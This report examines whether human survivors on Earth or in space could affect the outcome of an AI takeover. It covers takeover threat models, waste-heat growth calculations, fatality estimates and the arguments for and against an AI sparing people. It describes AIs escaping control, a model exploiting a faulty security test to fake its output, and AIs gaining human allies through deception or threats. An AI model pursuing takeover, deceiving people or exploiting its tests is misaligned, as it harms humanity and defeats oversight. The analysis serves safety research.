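# Whether human survivors on Earth or settlers in space would affect the outcome of an AI takeover

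## What a takeover is, and why it need not mean extinction

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems that act against their developers' intentions gain effectively all power over the world. The worry is about as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener among those who raised it, and notes that experts still disagree widely about how likely a takeover is, with some finding it implausible. Most of the research concerns prevention. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, found very little on what to do once an AI has begun to operate outside human control. Even less has been written about the people who might survive a takeover, in remote places or shelters on Earth or in settlements in space, and whether they could make any difference.

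The AI in these scenarios is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended. Ordinary training can produce misalignment. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This kind of failure doesn't require hostility toward anyone. Misalignment is also not the same as a takeover. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that people might still control an unaligned system through sufficient safety measures.

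Many scenarios also assume a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. In the first essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith treats this as a minimum standard. An AI can meet it and still be far from the most powerful one anybody could build. So two superintelligences might differ greatly in their ability to find a hidden group of people.

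"Takeover" suggests a single plot, which is one reason Carlsmith prefers "loss of control". Many AIs with different goals could escape human control separately and keep competing with one another, yet together hold all the power. They might seize nearly all of it, or people might already have handed most of it over by letting AIs run companies, armies and courts. In each case the AIs end up dominating the planet, "with humans sidelined, or dead". *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) likewise uses "takeover" as shorthand for total human disempowerment, and neither definition requires anyone to die.

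### Two worlds after a takeover

An AI takeover could end with every human dead. It could also leave survivors, for example a million people, about one in 8,000 of the present population. AIs would then decide how the world develops, and the survivors could not change that by vote, strike or revolt.

The first world illustrates extinction, the death of every human, and the second illustrates disempowerment, in which humans live on but no longer decide what happens to them or the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes such outcomes along three dimensions: whether humans survive biologically, how much capacity for civilisation remains, and how much influence humans have over their collective future. In the first world all three are gone. In the second, people survive without influence, but their capacity for civilisation could range from bare subsistence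 to comfortable towns with hospitals. A catastrophe could kill billions without causing extinction, so showing that AI could wreck global institutions is not enough to show that it would also kill everyone left.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment: domination (AIs illegitimately control what people do), incapacitation (people lose the ability to build decent daily lives) and disenfranchisement (humans lose their influence over the course of civilisation). The million people of the second world are disenfranchised by definition. Whether they also suffer the other two depends on how the AIs treat them, and they might have food, families and a good deal of personal freedom. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AIs to have extremely strong forms of power, and that the case for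 expecting this is speculative.

A world like this could also come about without a seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might replace human labour and thinking bit by bit, until people can no longer influence society by voting or by choosing what to buy.

Both worlds can count as an existential catastrophe, which is the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. As Sienicki and Sienicki recount, the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2002 counted both the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and a permanent, drastic cut in its potential. Toby Ord's later, shorter version, quoted in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) explains why the term has to cover more than extinction. Humanity might survive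 a disaster at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or a tyranny might take permanent control of the whole world, and either could be nearly as bad as everyone dying. Greaves also argues that location has no moral importance in itself. If Earth became uninhabitable while people thrived in comparably good settlements on other planets, the emptying of Earth would not be an existential catastrophe. But forty people in a failing Mars base would prevent extinction only for as long as they lived, and they would not save humanity's potential unless their settlement could recover and thrive.

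The second world is an existential catastrophe because it is permanent, and writers on takeover disagree about how much of that permanence they may assume. AISafety.info's *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic* treats it as part of the concept of takeover, since an AI that takes control for its own long-term purposes keeps that control. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that permanence needs its own evidence, beyond evidence that humans have lost power. Greaves adds that someone living shortly after a takeover could not know for certain that it would last. Requiring separate evidence seems right for this report, because defining takeover as permanent would assume, before anyone had examined the evidence, that free survivors could never weaken the AI's control.

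### Where the line for extinction falls

Even "extinction" has more than one meaning in this literature, and the differences fall on exactly the small groups that matter here.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 forecasters estimated the chances of various disasters. For AI, they estimated how likely it was to "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 or 2100, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. In a follow-up survey, participants answered a question about "human extinction" with no population threshold. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) instead defines extinction as the death of every human in the universe within 300 years of the takeover and because of it.

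The table applies these definitions to four outcomes of a takeover in the middle of this century. The last column uses the idea of lost potential.

| Outcome | Tournament, for 2100 | Greenblatt | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is alive a few years later | Extinction | Extinction | Yes, on the usual reading |
| 3,000 people are alive in 2100, and their descendants last | Extinction | Not extinction | Only if humanity never recovers |
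| A million people live on and decide nothing | Not extinction | Not extinction | Yes, if it is permanent |
| 20,000 people are alive in 2100, and the last of their line dies 350 years after the takeover | Not extinction | Not extinction | Yes |

The second row includes the survivors whose prospects are in doubt, such as a few thousand people in shelters or a first settlement on another planet. The tournament's wording counts them as already extinct, so its forecasts cannot show how likely it is that nobody would be left. Greenblatt's definition does separate a few survivors from none, but it also counts people as dead if an AI changes them without their informed consent into someone extremely different, for instance by rewiring their brains to approve of it. Humanity could therefore count as extinct even if the planet were full of living human bodies. People who agreed to have their minds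 scanned and run on computers would count as alive.

None of these choices is wrong, but two people using different definitions can look at the same future and disagree about whether humanity survived. Estimates based on different definitions are therefore not directly comparable.

### Full and partial takeover

In a full takeover, the AI holds effectively all power and nobody can take it back. In a partial takeover, the AI holds much power but still depends on humans, faces rivals or can be dislodged. The *International AI Safety Report* covers both by defining loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

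Gruetzemacher distinguishes scenarios where recovery is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. In the first case, governments need plans to contain the AI and then remove it. The plans would target five things an AI needs to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. These needs give a rough test of how complete a takeover is. While people still run the power stations, or while the robots cannot repair themselves, the AI needs human cooperation and the takeover is partial. Where recovery is impossible, Gruetzemacher does not assume that everyone dies. Such futures could range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and would be locked in indefinitely.

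*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar division, ranking scenarios by severity and by how hard it would be to interrupt the harm. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can still contain it, though this may take great resources. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the example. The scheme leaves out disempowerment as too uncertain, so the world of a million powerless people has no clear place in it. The scheme does not establish that a lasting takeover must kill everyone, though a reader might conclude this by taking the worst category to be the only permanent one.

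For people in remote places, a weaker AI is easier to survive in some ways and more dangerous in others. An AI that still depends on human workers or has rivals to fight has less attention and fewer machines to spare for a distant island. But people are also a greater threat to it, and Greenblatt thinks that less powerful AIs would be more likely to kill a large share of humanity to win.

### Four questions

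Survivors could affect the outcome of a takeover only if four conditions hold, and any of them may fail. "Survivors" here means people still alive on Earth, excluding those the AI feeds and houses, who live only as long as it keeps them alive. The same conditions apply to settlers in space.

1. Would anyone outlive the takeover itself, including any violence, disease or collapse of food supplies that came with it?
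2. Could those people last, as a small group without the trade, medicine and industry they had relied on?
3. Would the AI leave them alone?
4. Could they change anything?

The third question sets a takeover apart from a nuclear war or an asteroid impact. Those disasters end, so survivors can start to rebuild, whereas an AI in control keeps acting. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, another page by AISafety.info, compares it to a technological civilisation with its own growing industry, whose effects are not confined to a blast radius. To be left alone, survivors would have to escape both deliberate attack and the side effects of the rapid growth of the AI's factories, power plants and computers.

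If the answer at any step is no, the later steps don't matter. If nobody survives the takeover, it does not matter how small a population can sustain itself, and if the AI's factories cover the valley where the survivors live, they cannot carry out their plans for the next century. The requirement that survivors last is a little less strict than the others, because a group that eventually dies out might still affect the outcome before then.

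The four answers all depend on how capable the AI is and how complete its control is, so estimating their chances separately and multiplying them can give the wrong result. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all takeovers involve a weak AI, against which each step has an 80% chance of a "yes", and half involve a strong one, against which each step has a 20% chance. The average chance at each step is one half, and multiplying the four averages gives about 6%. The actual chance of four "yes" answers is about 21%, nearly all of it from takeovers by the weak AI. The survivors' estimated prospects therefore depend largely on what sort of AI is likely to have taken over. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise warn that the probabilities of their own three outcomes cannot in general be multiplied.

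In the fourth question, "affect the outcome" can mean three things. The most demanding is regaining control, so that humans again decide how the world develops. The least demanding is preserving the species, which a group does by staying alive, even if the AI never notices it. Between these is changing what the AI does, for example by causing it to use resources to guard against people, to bargain with them, or to refrain from something it would otherwise have done. This could happen even before a takeover. Gruetzemacher argues that a society well prepared for such an emergency would make a takeover harder for an AI to plan, and so might deter the attempt. Survivors can have one of these effects without the others. A group in a deep shelter might preserve the species for centuries without affecting the AI, and a group that died within a year might still have delayed it.

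### What kind of evidence there is

Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so all the evidence is indirect. Researchers have observed behaviour that might contribute to one, such as deception and self-replication. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of such behaviour in systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, much of which came from artificial settings, and is not a probability. The *International AI Safety Report* judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. Systems more capable than those either work examined now exist. Both works mainly address whether a takeover could begin, and provide little evidence about who would be alive ten years later.

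Six kinds of evidence concern what would happen after a takeover. Philosophers and AI researchers argue from what a powerful system with alien goals would have reason to do. Scenario studies examine whether an AI could physically reach everyone. Biologists and disaster researchers have worked out how small a population can be and still last, and what a refuge would need, usually assuming that nothing is hunting the people inside. Historical cases include conquered, hidden and protected peoples, but their opponents, whether hostile or indifferent, were always human. Engineers have studied what a settlement beyond Earth would need to survive without supplies from Earth. Forecasts and surveys record what informed people expect, rather than what they know. Each kind of evidence helps answer only one or two of the four questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the others. For example,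 proof that 500 people could live indefinitely on an island would not show whether an AI would let them.

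## Arguments about whether an AI in control would kill or spare those left

Nobody can test whether an AI in control of the world would leave the remaining people alone, so writers on the question have to argue from what such an AI would have reason to do and, to a lesser extent, from physics.

*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament who said the most common argument against extinction there was the difficulty of killing nearly everyone. People are widely spread, and many live in remote and harsh places, where an AI might not bother to pursue them as long as they posed no threat. AISafety.info largely agrees, but doubts that such people could survive the side effects of the AI's industrial growth.

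### Why indifference could be enough

People need sunlight, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures, and an AI's expanding industry could take or spoil all of these. AISafety.info gives examples of projects that would make Earth uninhabitable even though they are not aimed at people. An AI might cover the land with data centres and power plants, capture the Sun's energy before it reached Earth, cool the planet so that its computers ran more efficiently, or take whole planets apart for material.

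Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, tells the same story as a parable in the book's online supplement, on the page *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* An AI escapes its makers, uses up the biosphere for energy and strips the Sun of hydrogen so that it can spread quickly to other galaxies. There it stages endless puppet shows to satisfy some drive left over from its training. The AI takes the things people depend on because it can use them, not because it hates anyone.

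This would happen only if the AI had at least one goal that more energy and matter would always serve, and gave no weight to the people who also need them. Both assumptions can be disputed. An AI might be satisfied with a few power stations, just as plenty of people stop working once they have enough.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, replies that developers are selecting against AIs that are content with little. If a company's AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He adds that training an AI on harder and harder problems rewards persistence. His example is OpenAI's o1, which had to break into software as a security test. The software failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found a second fault that let it start a new copy of the software, and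 it set that copy to output the answer.

This example shows a model persisting at a puzzle somebody had set, but not that it had a goal beyond the puzzle, let alone one that would require all of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky has two separate arguments. A lazy AI might find that building an assistant that isn't lazy takes the least effort. And if training leaves an AI with a hundred different goals, only one of them has to be open-ended for the AI to keep finding uses for more energy. If several AIs hold power and one of them wants to expand fast, Greenblatt expects the expansion to happen unless the others agree to prevent it or fight it.

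One argument that an AI might spare survivors is that even a weak party usually has something to trade. This relies on the economic principle of comparative advantage, which Yudkowsky illustrates with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. If each country makes thirty of both for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead bakes all the buns for both countries and Sylvania makes 15 of Freedonia's hot dogs, they work 25 and 45 hours, so both gain even though Freedonia is faster at making both goods.

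But the calculation assumes that both countries survive and keep their land. It doesn't compare trading with Sylvania to taking it over, and Yudkowsky points out that European settlers in the Americas often found the land worth more to them than the trade. Similarly, once engines could do horses' work, the work of many horses was no longer worth the cost of their feed, and their numbers fell sharply.

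People have long been able to get rid of cows but keep more than a billion of them, because nobody can yet turn the same land and feed into something people would rather have. Cheap cultured meat could change that, so cows may be weak evidence that an AI would spare humans. The horses that remain in rich countries are there mostly because some people enjoy having them. If horses are the right comparison, the survivors' fate would depend less on their usefulness to an AI than on whether it had some fondness for them.

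### The waste-heat calculation

Waste heat is the easiest side effect to calculate. It requires no exotic technology and hardly depends on the AI's goals, because nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat.

Humanity's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). That is an average of about 19 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth, which reflects some 30% of it and absorbs about 120,000. The waste heat from human energy use is trivial at present. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts it at 0.04 watts per square metre, against 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. Energy supply also grows slowly. It rose by 1.7% in 2025, and at that rate would double in about 41 years.

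An economy without human workers might grow much faster. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. Today there is little point in building extra factories, because nobody would be free to staff them. Binder calculates that if machines did all the work and the economy put its output back into more machines, physical output would double about once a year. With construction delays, it would still double in well under two years, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would need closer to two years than one. Binder assumes no new technology, so an inventive AI might grow the economy faster. But these are estimates of how fast machines could multiply, and an AI might choose slower growth.

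Suppose energy use doubles every year, starting from 20 terawatts. Earth absorbs 6,000 times that much power from sunlight. Twelve doublings would multiply energy use by 4,096 and thirteen by 8,192, so the AI's waste heat would equal the absorbed sunlight after about twelve and a half years.

The warming follows from a law of physics: the heat that a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. In a steady state, Earth radiates as much as it takes in. Call the absorbed sunlight S, the waste heat W, the present average temperature T₀ (288 kelvin, or about 15 °C) and the new temperature T. At present S is proportional to T₀⁴. With the extra heat, S + W is proportional to T⁴. Dividing one by the other and taking the fourth root gives

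T = T₀ × (1 + W/S)^(1/4)

When W equals S, the bracket is 2 and its fourth root is about 1.19, so Earth's average temperature would rise from 288 kelvin to about 342 kelvin (69 °C). Long before that, it would cross several thresholds that Balbi and Lingam collected from earlier research.

| Years of yearly doubling | Energy use, in terawatts | Eventual warming | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 640 | 0.4 °C | |
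| 9 | 10,240 | 6 °C | May be enough for a global collapse of biodiversity |
| 10 | 20,480 | 12 °C | Heat stress could make large areas uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals |
| 12 | 81,920 | 40 °C | Close to the point (about 42 °C) where a planet can begin to lose its water |
| 12.6 | 120,000 | 54 °C | |

The formula leaves out a good deal, including two effects that would add to the warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Balbi and Lingam therefore regard the formula as an underestimate. When they applied it to the waste heat that a climate simulation had projected for the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gave 0.36 °C of warming, while the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

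The oceans would delay the warming because they take time to heat up. Heating all the world's seawater by 1 °C takes about 5.6 × 10²⁴ joules. By a rough calculation, even if the sea mixed the heat instantly from the surface to the bottom, energy use that doubled every year would warm it by 12 °C after about 16 years instead of 10. The real ocean mixes slowly, so its surface would warm sooner.

The rate of growth matters much more than these corrections. Reaching 12 °C of warming takes about ten doublings at any rate, which would be 20 years with a doubling every two years. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double at first, then two years to double again. If eight yearly doublings followed, all ten would take about 14 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post, reports a similar calculation by Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith, who used 15% a year, the recent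 growth rate of AI's electricity use. In their calculation, Earth's surface reached the boiling point of water after 67 years. At 2% a year, the average since the start of the industrial era, 12 °C of warming would take about 350 years, so an AI that expanded no faster than people have would give survivors centuries.

The amount of warming also depends on the source of the energy. Nuclear reactors and fossil fuels release heat that would otherwise have stayed stored. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the planet anyway, and add heat only by being darker than whatever they cover. Balbi and Lingam's equations give about 27 °C of warming even if perfectly black panels covered the entire Earth. An AI that relied on solar panels could avoid the highest temperatures in the table, but it would take sunlight and land from crops and forests.

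Remoteness may keep people far from the target of a strike, but it does little to protect them from waste heat, which spreads through the air and sea. People in Antarctica could bear 12 °C of warming more easily than people in India, but with waste heat doubling every year, only about two years separate 12 °C from 40 °C. A deep shelter would also warm up eventually, as the rock around it did, and to stay cool it would have to pump heat out into an even hotter world. The people inside would need their own power, air and food for as long as the AI's industry kept running.

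### Whether an AI would go to space and leave Earth alone

An AI with any foresight would anticipate the heat, which might also harm its own machines. In space it could keep adding radiators as it added computers, and it would have far more energy available. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy capture about 3,000 times, and that solar power in space could increase it about a billion times more. At one doubling a year, an AI would reach the first limit in under 12 years. After that, Earth would be a small and inconvenient part of its possessions, so some people conclude that it would leave the planet to its inhabitants.

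Moving industry into space would relieve the pressure on Earth's temperature, but an AI that can build more workers can expand in both places at once. People might have to choose between mining Australia and mining the asteroids because they have a limited number of engineers and a limited amount of money. The AI's factories would also start on Earth, where the mines, roads and power lines already are, and Earth would probably supply the material for the first launches. The most dangerous years for people on Earth might therefore come before the AI had much industry in space.

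An AI that succeeded in space could also endanger people on Earth without ever landing a machine there. If it wanted most of the Sun's output, it could surround the Sun with collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson swarm. The planet would go dark and freeze unless the AI left a gap for sunlight to reach it. The gap would have to follow Earth around its orbit for as long as anyone lived on Earth.

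Yudkowsky calculates that Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI would lose only that share by leaving the gap. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily spend $77 on any particular thing, but he won't unless he wants it. Yudkowsky concludes that the size of the Solar System gives an AI no reason to spare Earth, and only means that an AI that already has a reason would give up little by doing so.

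That seems right, and it defeats the claim that an AI would leave Earth alone simply because space is big. But an AI might have other reasons to spare Earth. It might value the biosphere as a record of four billion years of evolution, although its interest could end once it had copied the information it wanted. Or it might have learned from human writing that one shouldn't trample on beings who already exist. Keeping people alive would take even less energy than leaving Earth its sunlight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so by Yudkowsky's figures all of humanity needs about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

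### The case that very slight concern would be enough

Greenblatt accepts that an AI with full control and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, most likely through industrial expansion. But keeping people alive would take so few resources that even a very weak motive to do so might prevent this.

The main drawback for the AI of sparing people would be delay. It might have to pause while it built shelters, or hold back its most destructive projects until people were safe. Greenblatt thinks this would probably set back its expansion into space by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Even a short delay would leave the AI with slightly less, because the expansion of the universe slowly carries distant galaxies out of reach. But that process takes billions of years, and Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of everything the AIs could eventually obtain.

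Some ways of sparing people would use more of an AI's resources than others. Preserving Earth's environment would use the most, though probably still less than a billionth. Letting the oceans boil and keeping people in a shelter would use less. Scanning their brains and running the minds on computers might use only about a trillionth. An AI with only the slightest concern for people might therefore choose one of the options that use less, and people could survive but lose everything outside the shelter.

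Greenblatt names several possible sources of such concern. One is the AI's own preferences, since an AI trained by people, largely on what people have written, might come to care about them a little. Another is ordinary trade with aliens. If the AI expected to meet another civilisation some day, and some of its members would offer something in return for finding humans alive, the AI would have a reason to keep some alive.

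The third source is acausal trade, which is cooperation between parties who never meet or exchange messages. Each works out what the other would do and acts on a bargain that both can predict. For example, a civilisation in some unreachable part of the universe might have solved the alignment problem and care about people elsewhere who didn't. It could devote a little of its territory to whatever a misaligned AI wants, on condition that AIs of that kind spare their humans. An AI that foresaw this offer might keep its side of the bargain, although it could never check that the other side had done the same. A related idea is that an AI might spare humans because it cannot rule out living in a simulation whose makers reward mercy.

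Greenblatt mentions some difficulties with this argument. The AI would have to care about such bargains, and distant civilisations might have better uses for their resources than rescuing strangers. But sparing the survivors would take so few resources that it might be enough for a tiny fraction of those civilisations to offer a bargain.

An AI might also care slightly about people and still not save them. It might be impatient, so that even a month's delay would lose it far more than a millionth of what it cared about. Greenblatt notes that such an AI would also have less to gain from a long takeover and more reason to accept a deal with people. Several AIs might be racing one another to expand, and any that stopped to protect people could lose a substantial share of its resources to the rest. Finally, an AI might never get round to protecting people. People and organisations hardly ever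 act on their smallest priorities, even those that need few resources, because each one takes some effort to arrange. An AI in the middle of a huge building programme might be better placed to act on them, but it might not bother either.

### How Greenblatt reaches 25% and 50%

Greenblatt uses this reasoning to make numerical estimates, and warns that they are rough guesses about a very speculative subject. They all assume that a takeover has already happened.

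Greenblatt estimates a chance of about 85% that AIs would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, and a chance of about 20% that slight motivation would fail, for reasons such as impatience. That gives a nearly 70% chance (85% × 80%) that the motivation exists and is enough. Greenblatt then adjusts for a 30% chance that the AIs care much more, enough to give up over a thousandth of their resources, which lowers the chance of failure to about 15%. The possibility that they don't want to expand quickly lowers it slightly further.

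Besides dying from industrial expansion, people could die in the takeover itself, or because an AI wanted to kill them or change them beyond recognition. Greenblatt considers such a desire unlikely. Training might leave an AI with an odd preference about humans, but on reflection it would probably endorse something less specific than a wish about the people who happen to be alive now.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
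|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die; about 30% of people die on average |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

Humanity avoids extinction only if it escapes all three risks. If we treat them as separate, the chance of that is 85% times 96% times 95%, or about 78%. The remaining 22% chance of extinction is close to Greenblatt's estimate of about 25%.

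In the 75% of cases without extinction, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die. This roughly matches the table, where expansion kills an average of about 16% of people in these cases, the takeover about 21%, and hostile motives a few per cent more. Since 75% of 35% is about 26%, adding the 25% from extinction brings expected deaths to about half of everyone alive.

"Expected" here means an average over very different futures, including some in which nearly everyone lives and others in which nobody does. It doesn't mean that half the population surviving is the most likely outcome.

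The calculation starts with Greenblatt's estimate of a 15% chance that AIs would lack even slight motivation to keep people alive. That possibility accounts for nearly all the estimated risk of extinction from industrial expansion, so anyone who doubts the 15% figure also has to doubt the total.

### Objections to slight concern

Yudkowsky and Soares do doubt it. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their book's supplement, they argue that people benefit only if an AI cares about them "in precisely the right way". On this view, even slight concern is a narrow target, and the ignorance that led developers to build a misaligned AI would also make them miss it. Training would not produce such concern more or less automatically, as a weak version of good values. Soares thinks instilling even a little lasting concern is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment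 problem.

Part of their argument is that an AI's preferences would affect one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that cause animals agony, or the mosquitoes that kill children, if they had the power. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to change it to suit its other preferences. Even a promising preference, such as wanting free people to get what they want, could go wrong in many ways. The AI might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity to end. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

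Yudkowsky and Soares offer these examples as illustrations, not predictions, and expect that an AI would never start down this path. Many of the examples end with people alive in a bad or peculiar world, so they are better evidence that slight concern would rarely lead to a good future than that it would rarely leave anyone alive. The exception is drastic editing without consent, which Greenblatt's definition treats as death. If most slight concern took that form, the 25% estimate for extinction would be too low.

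A commenter on Greenblatt's post accepts the overall reasoning but puts the chance of even slight caring at no more than 10 to 15%. The commenter gives about 1% to concern that comes from training, because an AI that developers had successfully trained to have genuine concern for people probably wouldn't have taken over. Acausal trade with humans who had solved alignment gets another 1%, because such humans might be so rare that they had little to offer. Trade with aliens, whether causal or acausal, gets 5 to 10%. The aliens would have to be kind in a way that made the loss of humanity sadden them even if a trillion other happy beings existed elsewhere.

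If the commenter's figure replaces Greenblatt's 85% and nothing else changes, the chance of extinction rises from about a quarter to more than 80%. No experiment or historical record shows which figure is more accurate. The disagreement is about how training shapes an AI's values and how those values would change once the AI became far more capable and reflected on them.

The word "slight" is also ambiguous. An AI that cares slightly about people might give them a small share of its resources, or it might only weakly prefer that they live. A billionth of all the galaxies it could reach might still be a whole galaxy or more. An AI that mildly prefers a world with living people, but would rather have one more galaxy of computers, lets the people die whenever it has to choose between the two. Similarly, someone who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents doesn't spend 1% of the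 fruit budget on apples.

Greenblatt's argument depends on a different kind of concern, in which the AI sets aside a small share of its resources for people, however much else it could do with that share. People often behave this way. Most wouldn't wipe out an inhabited planet to gain an empty galaxy, even if they were convinced the galaxy was more useful. Another uncertainty behind the 85% is whether training would give an AI the same restraint or only a mild preference that stronger ones would outweigh.

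### People the AI keeps alive and people who escape it

Greenblatt's figures imply about a 75% chance that humanity survives a takeover, but the chance that free groups would remain is a separate question, because most of the argument concerns people the AI decides to keep. It might house them in shelters, run their minds on computers, or preserve part of Earth for them. Yudkowsky and Soares call such a future a "terrarium" and consider it a tragedy on a cosmic scale, even if the people inside are happy.

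People the AI kept alive would continue the species, but only while it had a reason to keep them. Survivors outside its care would last only if the AI failed to find them, ignored them or could not reach them, and if its industry left their surroundings fit to live in.

These two conditions can conflict. An AI that cared a little about people and was about to make Earth uninhabitable would have a reason to find everyone, including groups that had hidden successfully, and move them indoors. That would save their lives but end their independence. A completely indifferent AI might never look for them unless it feared that they would build a rival, but its expansion would eventually destroy their hiding place.

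In a possible middle case, the AI preserves Earth's environment but otherwise ignores the people living there. A community in a remote valley could farm, raise children and govern itself, much as wild animals live in a nature reserve. It would receive nothing directly from the AI but would still rely on it to leave the sunlight and the climate alone. This option would take more of the AI's resources than any other on Greenblatt's list, though probably still less than a billionth of them.

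Free groups could also survive for a time even if the AI did not care about them. It might lack the robots to expand quickly, spend its first years fighting rivals, or have no wish to grow. If energy use doubled every year from today's level, free groups would have about nine years before waste heat committed the planet to 6 °C of warming. If it grew at the historical rate of 2% a year, they would have about three centuries.

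## Arguments about what survivors could still change

People who stayed free after a takeover might use whatever time they had to build their own superintelligence, withhold work that the AI still needed, side with one AI against another, or outlast the AI. The arguments for and against these possibilities come mostly from essays and debates, though some of the claims can be checked with arithmetic.

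### Building a rival superintelligence

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives a reason for an AI to remove survivors even if it has no use for their land or sunlight. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which could threaten the first even if the people themselves might not. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than protecting every factory and computer from whatever they built next, or monitoring them all while they tried to evade detection.

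This argument only requires that people could cause the AI trouble, so survivors could be dangerous enough to hunt even if they had little prospect of regaining control. If nobody had learned to align a superintelligence before the takeover, one that people built in hiding afterwards would probably be misaligned too. It might take power from the ruling AI, but people would still have none.

To build a rival AI, survivors would need chips, electricity, skilled people and secrecy. They almost certainly couldn't make the chips, so they would have to use whatever the AI had left behind. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts described the chip supply chain as one of the most complicated ever created, with a few key firms at each step and much of the knowledge only in engineers' heads.

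Figures from Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) give a rough idea of what those chips could do. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level AI would take about 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy 10¹⁴ a second. A high-end AI chip of the mid-2020s does roughly 10¹⁵ a second. A group with 1,000 such chips, all working perfectly, would need 10¹² seconds, or nearly 32,000 years, to train the AI. Even if better methods cut the work a thousandfold, training would take 32 years. But the same chips could run 10,000 copies of an AI that had already been trained.

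A hidden group would therefore do better to save a copy of an AI from before the takeover than to train a new one. The copy would have to be one that the ruling AI had not tampered with and that would help them. The chips to run it, with their cooling, would draw about a megawatt, all of which would become heat that is hard to hide. The group would also need people who knew how to run the system. If those people were scattered among several shelters, they would have to travel or send messages, and either could give them away.

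In a comment on Soares's post, Christiano doubts that an AI would have to kill anyone to prevent all this. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion. Another commenter points out that even several superintelligent police AIs per person would not use much energy compared with the person's body. A million human bodies run on about 100 megawatts, or one part in 190,000 of humanity's present energy supply. An AI could easily supply another 100 megawatts for guards, although it would have to find people before it could guard them.

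Soares's argument is strongest just after a takeover, when the AI has few machines for watching people and many abandoned chips still work. Christiano's estimate fits an AI that already has a large industry. People under permanent guard might live long and comfortable lives but would have no chance to build a rival.

### While the AI still needs people

Karnofsky's essay is mainly about large numbers of AIs that are no cleverer than people. On its assumptions, the computing power that trained the first human-level AI could also run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Most of these copies would run in a few places, which people could attack or shut down once they recognised the danger. The AIs would therefore need a safe base, and probably human allies to rent or buy property for them. Karnofsky expected them to find these allies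 through promises, threats or deception.

Even with a safe base, the AIs would need electricity, spare parts and new chips. AI Impacts argued that an AI that killed everyone before it could supply these for itself would probably doom itself too. People run the power stations, and AI chips last about five to seven years. The AI could learn the missing skills beforehand, but it would have to practise them to be sure of them. People would notice an AI practising chipmaking much more easily than an AI lying about its goals.

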